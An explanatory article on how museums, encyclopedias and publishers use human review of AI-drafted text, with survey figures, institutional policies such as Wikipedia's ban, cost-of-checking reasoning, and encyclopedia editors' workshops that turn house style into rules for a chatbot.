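# Human review in AI-assisted cultural publishing: keeping control, trust and accessibility

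## What AI-assisted cultural publishing is and where people come in

AI-assisted cultural publishing is the use of language models, programs that generate text, to draft, describe, simplify or translate what a museum, encyclopedia, publisher or cultural magazine issues under its own name. This includes object labels, catalogue entries, encyclopedia articles, criticism, books, audio guides, and the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. A label has perhaps sixty words and usually no named author, while an exhibition review carries a critic's name and a judgement that cannot be checked against records. Readers tend to take all of these texts as the institution's own word, and few have the means to check them. That job falls to human review, in which a person examines a text and has the power to change or reject it.

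Visitors don't see much of the work that machines do. In the interview *Intelligenza Artificiale e patrimonio culturale*, Zelna Gentili lists transcribing and indexing digitised documents, suggesting metadata, linking names and places to controlled vocabularies, and translating or simplifying draft texts for different audiences.

### How many institutions use it

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, and the International Council of Museums (ICOM) conducted the broadest survey of museums, covering more than 400 in 90 countries in 2026. Blooloop's *Museums embracing AI without policies to guide its use, UNESCO-ICOM survey finds* (2026) reports that 57% of them already use AI, 55% have no AI policy, strategy or guidelines, and only 17% train their staff. The uses include administration (70%), communication (62%) and research and documentation (43%). Azernews' *UNESCO-ICOM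 survey* gives the 70% as a share of respondents, which seems inconsistent with only 57% using AI at all, so the activity figures presumably cover only the museums that use it. The 57% may also be too high, because ICOM (2026) put the questionnaire online and invited institutions of every type and size to complete it, and museums with no interest in AI had little reason to respond.

A much smaller Canadian survey, the Ontario Museum Association's *AI in Museums* (2026), found more refusal. Among its 75 respondents, mostly from small and medium-sized organisations, 43% neither used AI tools for work nor wanted to. In Italy, the Milan Polytechnic surveyed over 400 museums, monuments and archaeological sites. Maccaferri's *Artificial intelligence trudges through Italian museums* reports that 94% of them allow AI, though most still make limited use of it, and that 21% have invested in it themselves.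 They use it mostly for writing. Maccaferri's *Artificial intelligence, untapped potential in museums* lists content creation as the most common use, at 69%, in what appears to be an earlier round of the survey.

In book publishing, the Book Industry Study Group (BISG), an American trade body, and BookNet Canada gathered 771 survey responses in the summer of 2026. In BISG's *AI in Publishing 2026* (2026), 63% of respondents say their organisation uses AI, up from 48% a year earlier, while individual use fell to 38%. These are shares of respondents, several of whom may work for the same publisher. In the previous round, the most common uses were administration, marketing, audience engagement and data analysis (BISG, 2026), so much of the activity was only indirectly related to the books themselves.

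That shift from individuals to organisations matters for review because an employee who drafts a label in a general-purpose chatbot on her own initiative has no second reader unless she finds one. blooloop describes museum use as largely exploratory or led by staff, and Maccaferri quotes the survey's director saying much the same. BISG reports that larger book organisations are now building policies, training and controlled workflows. All these figures count organisations or people, so they don't show how many published texts began as a machine's draft.

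### How a language model writes, and why it can be wrong

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numerical weights until it assigns high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. They then train it further to favour answers that people rate as useful. To write, the program uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats.

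No step in that loop checks whether the sentence is true. The model produces a true statement when its training text, or the documents in the request, make the true words the likely ones. When neither does, the model will often still produce something, usually the kind of thing such sentences contain. After "This jug was made in", the likely continuation is a place name, whether or not anyone knows where the jug was made. The grammar and tone are equally good whether the statement is true or false, so an editor cannot judge accuracy from fluency.

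A fabrication, which many people call a hallucination, is a statement, quotation or source that a model produces without any basis. The usual remedy is grounding, which means restricting the model's text to supplied source documents so that an editor can trace each claim to one of them. Grounding reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the model can still add to the documents or distort them. It probably helps editors most by making the text checkable. Many products now run a web search before they answer, which is a weaker form of grounding because nobody at the institution chose the documents.

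### One label, from file to reader

In an invented example, a small town museum wants a short label for a stoneware jug with a bearded face on its neck. The jug's file holds three documents. The 1931 accession register records it as a gift, "dug up in a garden". A 1974 catalogue card reads "Frechen? c. 1600". Frechen is a pottery town near Cologne. In a 2009 report, a conservator noted that the handle is a modern replacement.

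The work starts with selecting sources. A curator first decides whether the file is good enough to write from, then which documents to give the model. She may leave out the donor's address, add a handbook on Rhenish stoneware, or decide that a person should write the label. A draft grounded in the selected sources should not include anything she left out.

The next step is to write the instruction that goes to the model along with the documents. It sets the length and the intended reader, and it can require the text to preserve any doubts expressed in the sources. When a museum reuses one instruction for hundreds of objects, an hour spent improving it is more useful than an hour spent on any single label, because the instruction affects them all.

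The model produces a draft: "Made in Frechen around 1600, this jug once served wine at the tables of wealthy merchants. Its original handle is worn from long use." People make the fewest decisions at this stage. They can keep the draft for review, run the request again, or write the label themselves. Running the request again will usually give different wording, because most systems choose words partly at random.

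In review, someone compares the draft with the file. The question mark after Frechen has gone, so a cataloguer's guess has turned into a fact. The wealthy merchants are a fabrication. The sentence about the handle contradicts the conservator. None of this is visible to a person who reads only the draft, which sounds exactly like a museum label. Even a person with the file open may glance at the card, see "Frechen" and "c. 1600", feel confirmed and pass over the question mark. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it, and reviewers with good intentions are open to it. The reviewer can correct the text, send it back or reject it. If she can do none of these things, she is only reading. (Whether her reading also satisfies the law is a separate matter.)

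Approval is separate from review, although in a small museum the same person often does both. Whoever approves a text takes on editorial responsibility, the duty to answer for it once it is published. They may refuse an error-free label if the tone is wrong or if a community with a stake in the object has not yet seen it.

At publication, someone still has to decide whether the text will appear on a wall, on a website or in an audio guide, which translations and simpler versions to offer, and whether to include a notice that AI had a part in writing it. Then a collector writes in to say that the coat of arms on the jug's belly belongs to a family that received it only in 1634. The curator decides whether she is right. If she is, "around 1600" was a residual error, meaning one that remained in the text after review. Comparing the text with the file could not have caught it, because the file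 was wrong too. In that case the label, audio guide, translations and catalogue card all need correcting, or the old date will return in the next draft.

### Four arrangements of review

The jug got individual attention. Institutions with more text than staff can use human reviewers in other ways, which differ in what the reviewer controls.

Traditionally, people approve every text before publication. The *Journal of Electronic Publishing* does this with machine translation. *Valuing the Role of the Editor* (Arbuckle and Adema) describes how the translation service DeepL produces a first version of an article, which the editor, the author and the copy editor then check. The journal has time for these checks because it publishes only themed special issues, and its editors write that taking the time is precisely what they are there for.

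Reviewing a sample suits large batches. Suppose the jug's museum generates descriptions for 2,000 photographs and an editor reads 50 of them, drawn at random. If 10% of the batch is faulty, the chance that all 50 look fine is about one in two hundred, so she will almost certainly notice. If 1% is faulty, the chance is about 60%, so more likely than not she will see no faults and the museum will publish 20 bad descriptions. A sample lets the editor estimate how bad the batch is and reject it as a whole, but it doesn't correct faults in the 1,950 descriptions she did not read. Libraries use a related method when they test a system against experts before relying on it. *Guest editorial* (Layne-Worthey and Downie, 2024) summarises a Swedish study in which Golub and colleagues compared five automatic methods of subject classification with the work of five expert cataloguers. A combination of algorithms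 did better than any single one, and Layne-Worthey and Downie consider the result promising for extending scarce human labour, though apparently not for replacing it.

With review after publication, people correct the text once it is already public. The Biblioteca Ambrosiana in Milan comes close to this with its Arabic manuscripts. Maccaferri reports that the library has applied automatic handwriting recognition to 250 of them, with another 1,500 to follow, and that users who search the resulting text can help to refine it. Scholars of Arabic manuscripts are well placed to spot a misreading, but museum visitors looking at a jug are not well placed to spot a mistake in its label, so a museum that reviewed labels this way would depend on a knowledgeable collector happening to visit.

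A system generates on-demand text in reply to a reader's query, and no editor sees it before the reader does. People can only set rules in advance about which documents the system may draw on, which subjects it must decline and what it should answer when the documents don't cover the question. Afterwards they can read the logs. In the earlier Italian survey, chatbots for visitors made up 26% of cases, and Maccaferri mentions one presented as the emperor Nero that gives historical information about the Colosseum and nearby sites. Live talks at Milan's planetarium raise much the same problem, because a web app translates them into 12 languages as the speaker talks, so an editor can hardly approve the translation beforehand.

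Readers often cannot tell which arrangement produced a text. HuffPost Greece's *Νέα έρευνα* opens with an automatic summary and a notice that such summaries may contain inaccuracies or omissions and that readers should read the whole article. This leaves part of the checking to the reader, who still cannot tell whether an editor checked the summary first. The English version of Maccaferri's article on Italian museums is labelled "Translated by AI". It opens with the same phrase repeated and later contains "47% half of cultural heritage institutions". Someone may have read the translation before publication, but these errors make that seem unlikely.

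### Control, trustworthiness and accessibility

Editorial control is an institution's power to decide what it publishes, in what form and by what standard. An institution can have that power over individual texts, as with the jug, or only over batches of texts and rules.

A museum is trustworthy if its texts agree with the evidence and someone corrects them when they don't, but this is different from whether visitors trust it. The American Alliance of Museums' *AI in Museums and Community Trust* (2026) draws on a national survey of American museum-goers. More than 70% of respondents did not want AI to write exhibition text, and only 9% were comfortable with museums using it whenever they wished, according to *US survey explores museum visitors attitudes towards AI* by NEMO, the network of European museum organisations. HuffPost Greece adds that 43% want people alone to make everything a museum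 puts out, including emails. These figures measure trust rather than trustworthiness. A museum could lose these visitors even if it checked every AI draft carefully, and it could keep their confidence with human-written labels that nobody had verified for decades.

Accessibility here covers disability, reading level and language. A blind visitor needs alt text, the written description attached to a digital image. Other readers need plain language or easy language, which is simpler still and follows set rules. Many need a translation. Institutions address some of these needs more often than others. *Le competenze digitali nel ciclo di vita dell'organizzazione culturale* (Agostino, 2025) reports that of 436 Italian museums and sites, 68% have projects for linguistic accessibility, 49% have projects for cognitive accessibility, and 19% have no accessibility projects.

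The three aims compete because review takes time. If a careful check of one description takes fifteen minutes and the jug's museum can spare 100 hours a year, its 2,000 photographs will take 500 hours, or five years. Halfway through that time, a blind visitor will still find no description on 1,000 of them. If the museum instead publishes the whole batch unread and 5% is wrong, that visitor gets 1,900 accurate descriptions at once and 100 false ones, with no way to tell which are which. Layne-Worthey and Downie report a similar problem from a project on community-made digital heritage, where careful work by hand takes too many resources to sustain at scale, while crude automation tends to erase what the material meant to the people who made it.

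It isn't settled whether machine drafts save staff time. In the Ontario Museum Association survey, 36% of respondents named saved staff time as a benefit, but one objected that checking an AI's output properly takes as much research as producing it, so doing the work oneself is more efficient. BISG reports that 72% of professional AI users in the book trade feel more efficient or productive, but this is their own estimate and may not include the time colleagues spend checking. The Ontario objection seems right for a new label on a poorly documented object, where research is most of the job. It is weaker for a simplified version of a label that a curator has already approved, because the reviewer only has to compare two short texts and can approve far more text for publication in an hour.

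## Deciding which texts a model may draft

Before an institution lets a model draft a text, it needs to know how long the text will take to check. Some institutions apply one policy to everything they publish. A few accept no generated prose, others let people use AI for the work behind a text but require them to write it themselves, and others accept generated drafts that a person has reviewed. These categories are less distinct in practice because most of the bans and permissions are only partial.

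### Publishers that accept no generated prose

English Wikipedia's ban is the easiest to study because volunteers debated it in public. Futurism's *Wikipedia Editors Tried and Tried to Work With AI Content* gives the result of 20 March 2026 as 40 to 2. The count matters less than it would in a ballot because this was a request for comment, which, as Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, is an open discussion in which Wikipedia editors look for consensus.

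Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models forbids editors from using a model to generate or rewrite article content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch. There are two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, provided the model adds no content. (Futurism quotes what seems to be a slightly later wording, with "basic copyedits" in place of "refinements".) They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate.

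Supporters of the ban had different reasons. The guideline's stated reason is that generated text often breaks core policies, such as the rule that readers must be able to verify what an article claims. Lebleu, the editor who proposed the ban, stressed workload. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, Lebleu describes editors overwhelmed by a growing number of administrative reports about language models. Lebleu also told Adair that an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of actions by itself, can disrupt the site around the clock. Another editor, Barkeep49, thought it was important that humans write Wikipedia.

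Of those reasons, the argument from workload will weaken if models make fewer mistakes or checking takes less work, but someone who wants people to write the encyclopedia will still have no reason to change her mind. The workload argument hasn't weakened much so far. Kitson's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026) reported that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June 2026 that newer models fabricate less but that the problem was still "very, very bad". In October, Lebleu's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), published in IBTimes UK, was still discussing unreliable citations.

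German-language Wikipedia was more divided. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports a vote of 208 to 108 for a ban in February 2026. The ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, and administrators can permanently block repeat offenders. Some AI help with translation and research is still allowed.

Two Nordic encyclopedias, Lex in Denmark and Store norske leksikon in Norway, have also banned the publication of AI-generated content, according to *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026). *Editorial Alignment* argues that editorial work makes an encyclopedia trustworthy and distinguishes it from other sources, and that a commercial model is already shaped by its developer's values. On that view, an encyclopedia that published a model's prose would give up the editorial work its readers value. Sweden's national encyclopedia evidently sees this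 differently, since it offers an AI assistant called AI-Martin. All three encyclopedias face much the same technology, so the technology alone doesn't settle what a model should be allowed to write.

### AI for the work behind the text

The *New York Times* lets its freelancers, including essayists and book reviewers, use AI for "high-level" brainstorming and almost nothing else. Futurism reports that they may not use it to draft, edit, rephrase or tidy their writing, or submit anything they have put into an AI tool. This is stricter than Wikipedia's rule, which lets editors take a model's advice on punctuation. The newspaper's stated reason is that submissions must be the product of human creativity and the freelancer's own original work.

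Staff journalists at the paper have separate guidelines and approved tools. The distinction is understandable, because an editor can train a colleague and ask to see her notes, which is harder with a freelancer who sends in one essay a year. But it is not obviously safe, since one of the errors that preceded the latest reminder to freelancers was in a bureau chief's article. The rule for freelancers is also hard to apply in borderline cases, because they may brainstorm with a chatbot but may not let it guide their writing, and only they know when brainstorming became guidance.

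Wiki Education, an organisation that brings new editors to Wikipedia, came to a similar position from experience. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* advises newcomers never to paste a chatbot's output into an article, but says they may use one to identify gaps in an article, find relevant sources and work out where to get them. The organisation tried this with seven classes in autumn 2025 and asked students to fill in an anonymous form each time they used AI. Students described AI as helpful in 87% of the 102 responses, and nobody reported drafting text with it. However, they had just been told not to draft with AI, so they had little reason to admit it, even anonymously. Nor is finding AI helpful evidence that the articles improved. Still, a bad suggestion plausibly does less damage during research, since a student who looks up a suggested source soon finds out whether it exists.

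Using a model only internally can still affect what readers get. If a curator asks a model which five documents in a file matter and reads only those, she may miss an important document the model left out, even though she writes every word of the label herself.

### Generated drafts under review

The National Gallery of Art in Washington accepts generated text under conditions that its chief information officer, Robert Stein, set out in the Museum Publishing Digital Interest Group's *Generative AI and Museum Publishing* (2026). The Gallery currently allows no unsupervised use. Staff must review all output before using it and disclose when a tool helped to create text for the public. They must put text through the usual approval, whether or not AI helped to produce it, and may enter non-public data only into approved tools. They should not use generative AI if they think the use might affect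 people's safety, or their rights because of implicit bias. The Gallery first issued the policy in June 2024, basing it on a US government memorandum about federal agencies' use of AI.

Keeping the usual approval is probably the most valuable of these rules, because the people already responsible for the Gallery's texts can still reject them. Some museum publishers don't want to use AI at all. In the interest group's survey, 11 people answered with some version of "I haven't" or "I won't".

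News publishers have detailed rules for using AI to draft short texts that journalists then review. At the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, journalists may generate a summary once an article has been approved for imminent publication, and they must read, edit and check the summary themselves. This order makes sense because the model works from a text that an editor has already approved, and the journalist can check the summary against it. The news site Nettavisen uses generated text mainly to supplement articles, for example with fact boxes, and tells its journalists to avoid it for material that needs a lot of fact-checking, such as statistics.

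Norwegian book publishing restricts AI-generated text in fiction without banning it outright. *Addendum til normalkontraktene for skjønnlitteratur om generativ kunstig intelligens* (2024), a set of contract clauses from the Norwegian publishers' association, Forleggerforeningen, requires the author to guarantee that AI did not write the work. If the work contains generated text, the author must tell the publisher, and the text must be marked like a reference to any other source. A novelist could therefore include a chatbot's reply as a kind of quotation. The publisher promises not to process the work with AI without the author's consent, except for ordinary spelling and editing functions.

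### The cost of checking

The main argument for a ban is that a model can write in seconds what a person needs hours to check. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* says that generating bogus content quickly is a problem unless editors can delete it just as quickly.

Wiki Education used Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, none from before the release of ChatGPT. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles. They expected invented sources, but found them in only 7%. More than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information attributed to them. This fault is worse because a reviewer can spot an invented book with one search, but has to get and read a real book to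 find that it doesn't support a sentence. Wiki Education concluded that the cleanup took far more time than the contributors had probably spent writing, and that its staff could have researched and written the articles themselves in less time than it takes to verify generated ones.

A machine draft saves time only if

D + C + F < W

where D is the time spent on preparing and running the request, C the time spent on checking, F the time spent on fixing what the check finds, and W the time a person would need to research and write the text from scratch. In Wiki Education's articles D was tiny and C enormous. But these were difficult conditions. Newcomers wrote the articles, probably in many cases by asking a chatbot for text without giving it the sources first, and they did so with models from 2025 or earlier. A museum that grounds a label in three documents from its own file has a much smaller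 C.

It also matters who spends the time. On Wikipedia, one person saves hours by generating an article that other people then spend hours checking, which is why Wikipedia's essay on large language models discourages editors from adding to other volunteers' maintenance work. In a museum, the same budget pays for drafting and checking, so somebody has a reason to notice when a draft takes more time to check than it saves. That reason is weaker when one department generates drafts and another checks them. If a marketing team sends 300 drafts to two curators, the team saves time and the curators lose it, as happens on Wikipedia.

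Bans need staff time as well. In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education used Pangram to check newcomers' edits almost as they made them, and received 1,406 alerts, of which 314 concerned live articles. Based on the trend, staff had expected about 25% of participants to add generated text to articles, but only 5% did. The size of the checks' effect is uncertain because the 25% was a projection and there was no comparison group. Still, checking whether a machine wrote a passage is much quicker than verifying every sentence in it. But the result can be wrong, and Wikipedia's guideline requires more than stylistic signs before anyone faces sanctions, because some people write like language models.

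### Texts that nobody would otherwise write

The usual reply to the argument from cost is that W can be irrelevant, because nobody was going to spend it. Image descriptions are the clearest example. According to the 2026 conference programme of MCN, an association for museum technology, the Cleveland Museum of Art and the National Gallery of Art have used generative AI to publish online visual descriptions of every primary image in their collections. Cleveland Museum of Art's *AI in Service of Art, Learning, and Accessibility* reports a total of more than 68,000 objects for Cleveland, and Fakewhale's *The National Gallery of Art in Washington Uses AI* reports more than 140,000 works for the National Gallery.

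At fifteen minutes each, 140,000 descriptions would take 35,000 hours, or about twenty years of one person's full-time work. For most of these images the fair comparison is then between a text that may be wrong and no text. If a share p of the texts is wrong, a correct text does a reader b of good and a wrong one does h of harm, publishing the batch is better than publishing nothing when

(1 − p) × b > p × h

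If 5% of texts are wrong, a batch does more good than harm as long as a wrong text does less than 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A text that mistakes a goat for a sheep in a landscape easily meets this condition.

The reply holds in fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suppose. The sum relies on averages, which are a poor guide where a single error could be very serious. Whether a text would otherwise never be written also depends partly on budget decisions. A museum that can't describe 140,000 works by hand might manage the 2,000 that visitors look up most. And a missing text can be better than a bad one, because readers who find nothing know they have to look elsewhere, while those who find a bad article with sound-looking citations have no reason to. Wikipedia lacks many articles that nobody may ever write, and its editors still refused to have models write them.

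Staff who don't have time to write a text may still have time to check one. At two minutes each, a sighted person would need about 4,700 hours, or between two and three years of work, to compare 140,000 descriptions with their images. A large museum could divide this work among its staff. A two-minute check would miss some errors that a fifteen-minute check would find.

According to *Making Art Accessible to All*, the Cleveland Museum of Art uses a program to score how closely each image description matches its image. The museum publishes descriptions that score above a threshold directly and has people review the rest. It also promises that no exploratory AI project will go public without human review and approval. That approval presumably applies to projects as a whole, since a description with a good score can go online before anyone has read it.

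The National Gallery's policy seems to rule out unsupervised AI, and Stein questioned whether it should. On one slide, he asked when the Gallery should consider it, with positions ranging from not using it at all, which is current policy, to "Stop worrying so much and pursue scale quickly".

### Five questions

An institution can decide what a model may draft by type of text, because a single policy would treat a description of a goat in a landscape and an account of a disputed acquisition alike. For each type, it can ask five questions in order.

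1. What harm could an error do, and to whom? A wrong date on a jug annoys a collector. A wrong statement about who sold a painting in 1938 can hurt a family and weaken a legal claim.
2. Does a source exist to check against? It has to be one that the reviewer can open, and good enough to show that the draft is wrong.
3. Is the text fact or interpretation? A reviewer can compare "oil on canvas" with the record, but no document will tell her whether a late portrait is "resigned". Norway's National Museum draws this line in Nasjonalmuseet's *Responsible use of AI in the collection*, where it limits generated descriptions to what can be observed in the image and excludes assumptions about meaning or intention.
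4. How many texts are there? People can read forty carefully. With 40,000, the choice is probably between a sample, a quick look at each and a very long wait.
5. What do readers get if the institution publishes nothing? Sometimes a person would have written the text anyway, and sometimes a catalogue entry already tells readers most of what they need.

A model should not draft a text that could cause serious harm, lacks a source or is mostly interpretation. Any one of these is enough to rule it out. For the remaining texts, the number needed and what readers would have otherwise help the institution decide how much checking is enough. If it considered these factors first, an institution with a large backlog could justify generating almost anything.

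### A wall label, an image description and an event notice

Suppose a museum is preparing an exhibition of forty pots and needs a wall label for each. An error would usually do little harm, although visitors may read it for years. If a pot has a full and recent catalogue entry, a model can draft the factual part of the label and a curator can check it line by line. If the file is thin, and the research takes three hours and the writing twenty minutes, a model that writes the label instantly saves at most a tenth of the time, before counting the time the curator spends checking it. Any sentence about why the pot matters is interpretation, so the curator should write it. Forty labels are few enough for her to review individually, and visitors lose nothing if she writes them all herself, as she would without a model. The museum can allow drafts here, but it shouldn't expect to gain much.

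For descriptions of its 30,000 online images, the same museum has much more reason to use a model. The source is the image itself, and any sighted colleague can compare the two. If the instruction keeps the model to what is visible, there is little interpretation. Most errors are minor, though blind readers can't catch them. Without descriptions those readers get a title, an artist and a medium. The museum can reasonably generate the batch, have people look at a large sample, and set aside for individual review the images where a mistake could hurt someone, such as photographs of identifiable people. (It also needs someone to write the remaining descriptions by hand. National Gallery of Art's *Collection Image Descriptions* has guidelines for sighted authors, drawn from all the Gallery's divisions.)

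A model may draft event notices, because the details that matter all come from the booking system and a colleague can check the date, time, place, price and access in about a minute. An error is trivial for most readers, but a wheelchair user might travel an hour to a talk because the notice wrongly promised step-free access. A plain template that copies those five details from the booking system would be safer, because it can't add invented ones. The model would then be useful only for the two sentences about what the talk covers, which the speaker can approve.

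### Colonial and sacred objects

Suppose the museum holds a carved figure that a colonial officer brought home in 1897. The register lists it as "fetish, presented by Capt. Harris". The community it came from regards the figure as sacred.

An error could insult living people or misstate how the museum came to own the figure. The available source came from Captain Harris or a colleague, and a draft based on it would repeat "fetish" and "presented". As with the jug's date, checking the draft against the file would not help. Nearly every word involves interpretation, since "collected", "acquired" and "looted" give different accounts of the same event. The model should not draft this text, and the museum should not write it alone.

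The remaining issue is authority, which is separate from accuracy. Te Papa (2025), New Zealand's national museum, includes recognition of Māori rights and interests among the principles in its AI guidelines. Decisions about AI there must take account of Mana Taonga (recognition of the authority of communities connected with the museum's treasures), Te Tiriti (the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown) and Māori data governance (Māori authority over data about Māori people and culture). A separate principle requires a qualified person to review whatever AI creates or modifies. Keeping these principles separate makes sense because a curator may be qualified to judge whether a text about a carving is correct but have no right to decide whether the museum should publish it.

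A community's authority over a text has to start before drafting. By the time a museum asks for comments on a finished draft, it has already chosen the sources and vocabulary, and it may have put restricted knowledge into a commercial system. Ordinary data rules won't necessarily keep that knowledge out. The National Gallery of Art lets staff use any commercial AI tool with public information, which it defines as anything a member of the public could easily find online. That is a sensible test for confidentiality, but an ethnographer's 1910 account of a closed ceremony may pass it even though the people described never agreed to its publication.

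Waiting for permission has drawbacks. Consultation can take years, members of a community may disagree about who speaks for it, and for some objects nobody yet knows which community to ask. Meanwhile, an object without a description is hard to find, including for descendants looking for it. A museum can partly address this by publishing a bare record with the place, the date of arrival and a person to contact, unless the community asks it to withhold even that. It does not need a model to write this record, and it should leave the rest until the people concerned have decided whether they want a text, who should write it and what it should leave out. They may also decide to use a model themselves, for instance to transcribe the officer's letters.

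If the museum describes every primary image in its collection in one run, the model will write a text about the carved figure even if nobody asks for one. The description might be accurate about the wood and the pigment and still reveal to the public what the community keeps for initiates. A sample of a few hundred images would probably not include the figure, so someone has to go through the collection and exclude such objects before the run starts.

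## Writing the standard the model must follow

Once an institution decides what a model may draft, it has to write down its expectations. Most institutions already have a style guide, but they wrote it for people who could ask a colleague when it was vague. A new museum editor who reads "keep the tone measured" will look at a few old labels and work out what it means. A model gets only the words, and its output depends largely on how other people used those words in its training text.

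An editorial standard affects what a model produces only if someone turns it into instructions, restrictions on sources, a fixed output format and a set of test questions. Institutions probably rely too much on instructions, because they are the easiest to write.

### From written rules to a working system

Instructions are text sent to the model with every request. The museum with the bearded jug could add "keep every doubt expressed in the sources". This makes the label much more likely to keep the question mark after Frechen, but doesn't guarantee it. Conventional software applies a rule the same way every time, but Enni and colleagues point out that developers can find out how a language model behaves only by trying it. Instructions can also conflict. If one calls for forty words and another for every doubt, the model will produce a compromise that nobody at the museum chose.

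To restrict a model's sources, developers usually put a search program between the reader's question and the model. The program searches the institution's own texts and gives the model the few passages that seem most relevant. The Swedish public broadcaster Sveriges Radio has a chatbot of this kind that draws only on its own journalism, according to *Ask away* (2025), an article by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters that helped to build the chatbot. The institution fully controls what the search can find but has less control over the answer, because the model can still add to its sources or distort them. Restricting the sources also doesn't improve the institution's own texts, so the model will summarise a bad article if the search finds one.

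With a fixed output format, the model fills in a form instead of writing freely. The form might have one field for a short answer, one for details and one for sources. Developers can use constrained generation, in which software blocks any text that would break the form, so that every answer has all three parts. This doesn't guarantee that the content is right. The short answer can be wrong, and a model that has to name a source may name an irrelevant one.

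Test questions are sample requests with notes on what a good answer must and must not contain. Staff run them before launch and again whenever the model, the instructions or the sources change. The tests show roughly how often the system breaks a rule, so someone can refuse to launch it if that happens too often, but they don't stop it from breaking rules.

### Two workshops at a Nordic encyclopedia

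An institution can only give a model a standard that it has written down, and editors follow many rules they have never put into words. Enni and colleagues tried to identify these rules with the editors of an unnamed Nordic online encyclopedia, which was developing a chatbot to answer readers' questions. The project team had already decided that the chatbot should answer from the encyclopedia's articles rather than the model's general knowledge, decline questions outside the encyclopedia's field, and prioritize the most relevant material over complete coverage.

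The first workshop took place in late 2025, with four senior editors, a project manager and one researcher. All four editors helped to train new colleagues, so they were used to explaining the house's standards. They criticised a prototype, described what they would like instead and proposed ways to get there. They worried most about the articles, which varied in quality, sometimes contradicted one another and were sometimes out of date. The editors could tolerate an old article that only a determined reader would find, but they did not want a chatbot to give its contents to anyone who asked. They also disliked the prototype's formal tone, which matched the articles but did not suit the encyclopedia's current readers, most of whom are young people and non-academics.

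The workshop produced plans, such as giving more weight to recent and better articles, but no usable rules on style. The editors knew what tone they wanted but could not describe it precisely enough for a system to follow without an editor reading each answer.

The second workshop, in spring 2026, therefore started from editing. Four senior editors took part, three of them from the first workshop, along with the project manager and two researchers. Beforehand, each editor received 20 questions that users had asked a public prototype, along with the prototype's answers, and chose three answers to edit as they would any other text. In the session, the editors presented their changes, and the group turned their reasons into a growing list of values, practices and limits. The group let contradictions stand at first, then resolved them or noted which entry took priority.

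Next, the editors read four answers that the researchers had generated in styles meant to provoke them. One imitated a plain-language factual assistant, another a popular-science storyteller, a third a friend talking to middle-school pupils of the same age, and the last a social media account, with emojis. The editors could now change a text only if something on the list justified the change. If nothing did, they had to amend the list. Finally, they ranked the entries by value and by the effort needed to implement them.

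The real answers mostly led to comments about content and structure. When one user asked about train departures, the prototype gave a history of the stations, followed by a note that an encyclopedia was the wrong place to ask. An answer about a dialect left central terms unexplained. Another, about a form of neurodivergence, contained nothing false, but its omissions could confirm readers' prejudices. The editors thought this very problematic. One said such an answer would have to be longer, although the editors also wanted answers to reach the point sooner.

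### Five values and twelve rules

The editors settled on five values: respecting readers' time and attention, giving suitable context, teaching well, not talking down to anyone, and keeping a neutral, measured tone. The group derived twelve rules from these values. The standard contains only the rules, which are in the left-hand column below. The right-hand column lists possible ways for an institution to hold a model to each rule.

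| Rule | How to enforce or check it |
|---|---|
| Start with a paragraph that gives the answer and main points | The format guarantees a first paragraph; a person judges whether it answers the question |
| Show how the system understood the question | The format guarantees the field; a person judges its content |
| Define essential concepts | Instruction; a person judges which concepts are essential |
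| Keep the text simple, without academic style or needless jargon | Instruction; a readability score gives a rough check |
| Give the place and period of historical facts | Instruction; a person checks |
| Follow the house style on formal points such as abbreviations | A program can find most breaches |
| Illustrate key concepts with examples from the source material only | Source restriction; a person compares the answer with the source |
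| Save the details for the main text | The format can limit the length of the first paragraph |
| Avoid emotional language and value judgements | Instruction; a person judges |
| Avoid addressing the reader | A program can search for "you" and "your" |
| Avoid assumptions about the reader | Instruction; a person judges |
| Avoid figurative and narrative language | Instruction; a person judges |

A program can check perhaps five of the twelve, and for three of those it can check only whether a paragraph exists or is short enough. The rest depend on the model following its instructions, which it usually will, and on people reading a sample of the output.

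The encyclopedia's developers began with the format. They replaced conversational replies with impersonal text that opens with a summary, followed by an optional note on how the system understood the question and a longer section for readers who want it. Enni and colleagues explain that they chose these changes because the editors gave them high priority and the available techniques suited them. That is a sensible place to start, but an institution may never get to the harder changes if it always starts with the easy ones. The neurodivergence answer did not lead to a rule of its own. Only the general value of suitable context covers it, and neither a form nor a word search can enforce that value.

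### One answer rewritten

In an invented example, a reader asks an encyclopedia's chatbot why an old jug has a face on it. Before the editors' workshop, the system might have answered like this:

> You've probably seen a Bartmann jug, with its grumpy bearded face, in a museum. Rhineland potters made large numbers of these jugs in the 16th and 17th centuries, and people drank beer from them in taverns. People later turned the jugs into a cruel joke about Cardinal Bellarmine, but the face probably began as the wild man of folklore.

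Suppose the encyclopedia's article supports every statement in the following version, which keeps to the twelve rules:

> The bearded face on old German stoneware jugs probably represents the wild man, a hairy forest-dweller in European folklore, but its origin is uncertain.
>
> *Question understood as:* why Bartmann jugs have a face.
>
> A Bartmann ("bearded man") jug is a round-bellied vessel of stoneware, a hard, watertight pottery. Potters in the Rhineland, in what is now western Germany, made these jugs in the 16th and 17th centuries. Many also bear a coat of arms, such as Amsterdam's. English speakers sometimes call them Bellarmines, after Cardinal Robert Bellarmine (1542–1621), an Italian opponent of Protestantism, although potters were using the face before he was born.

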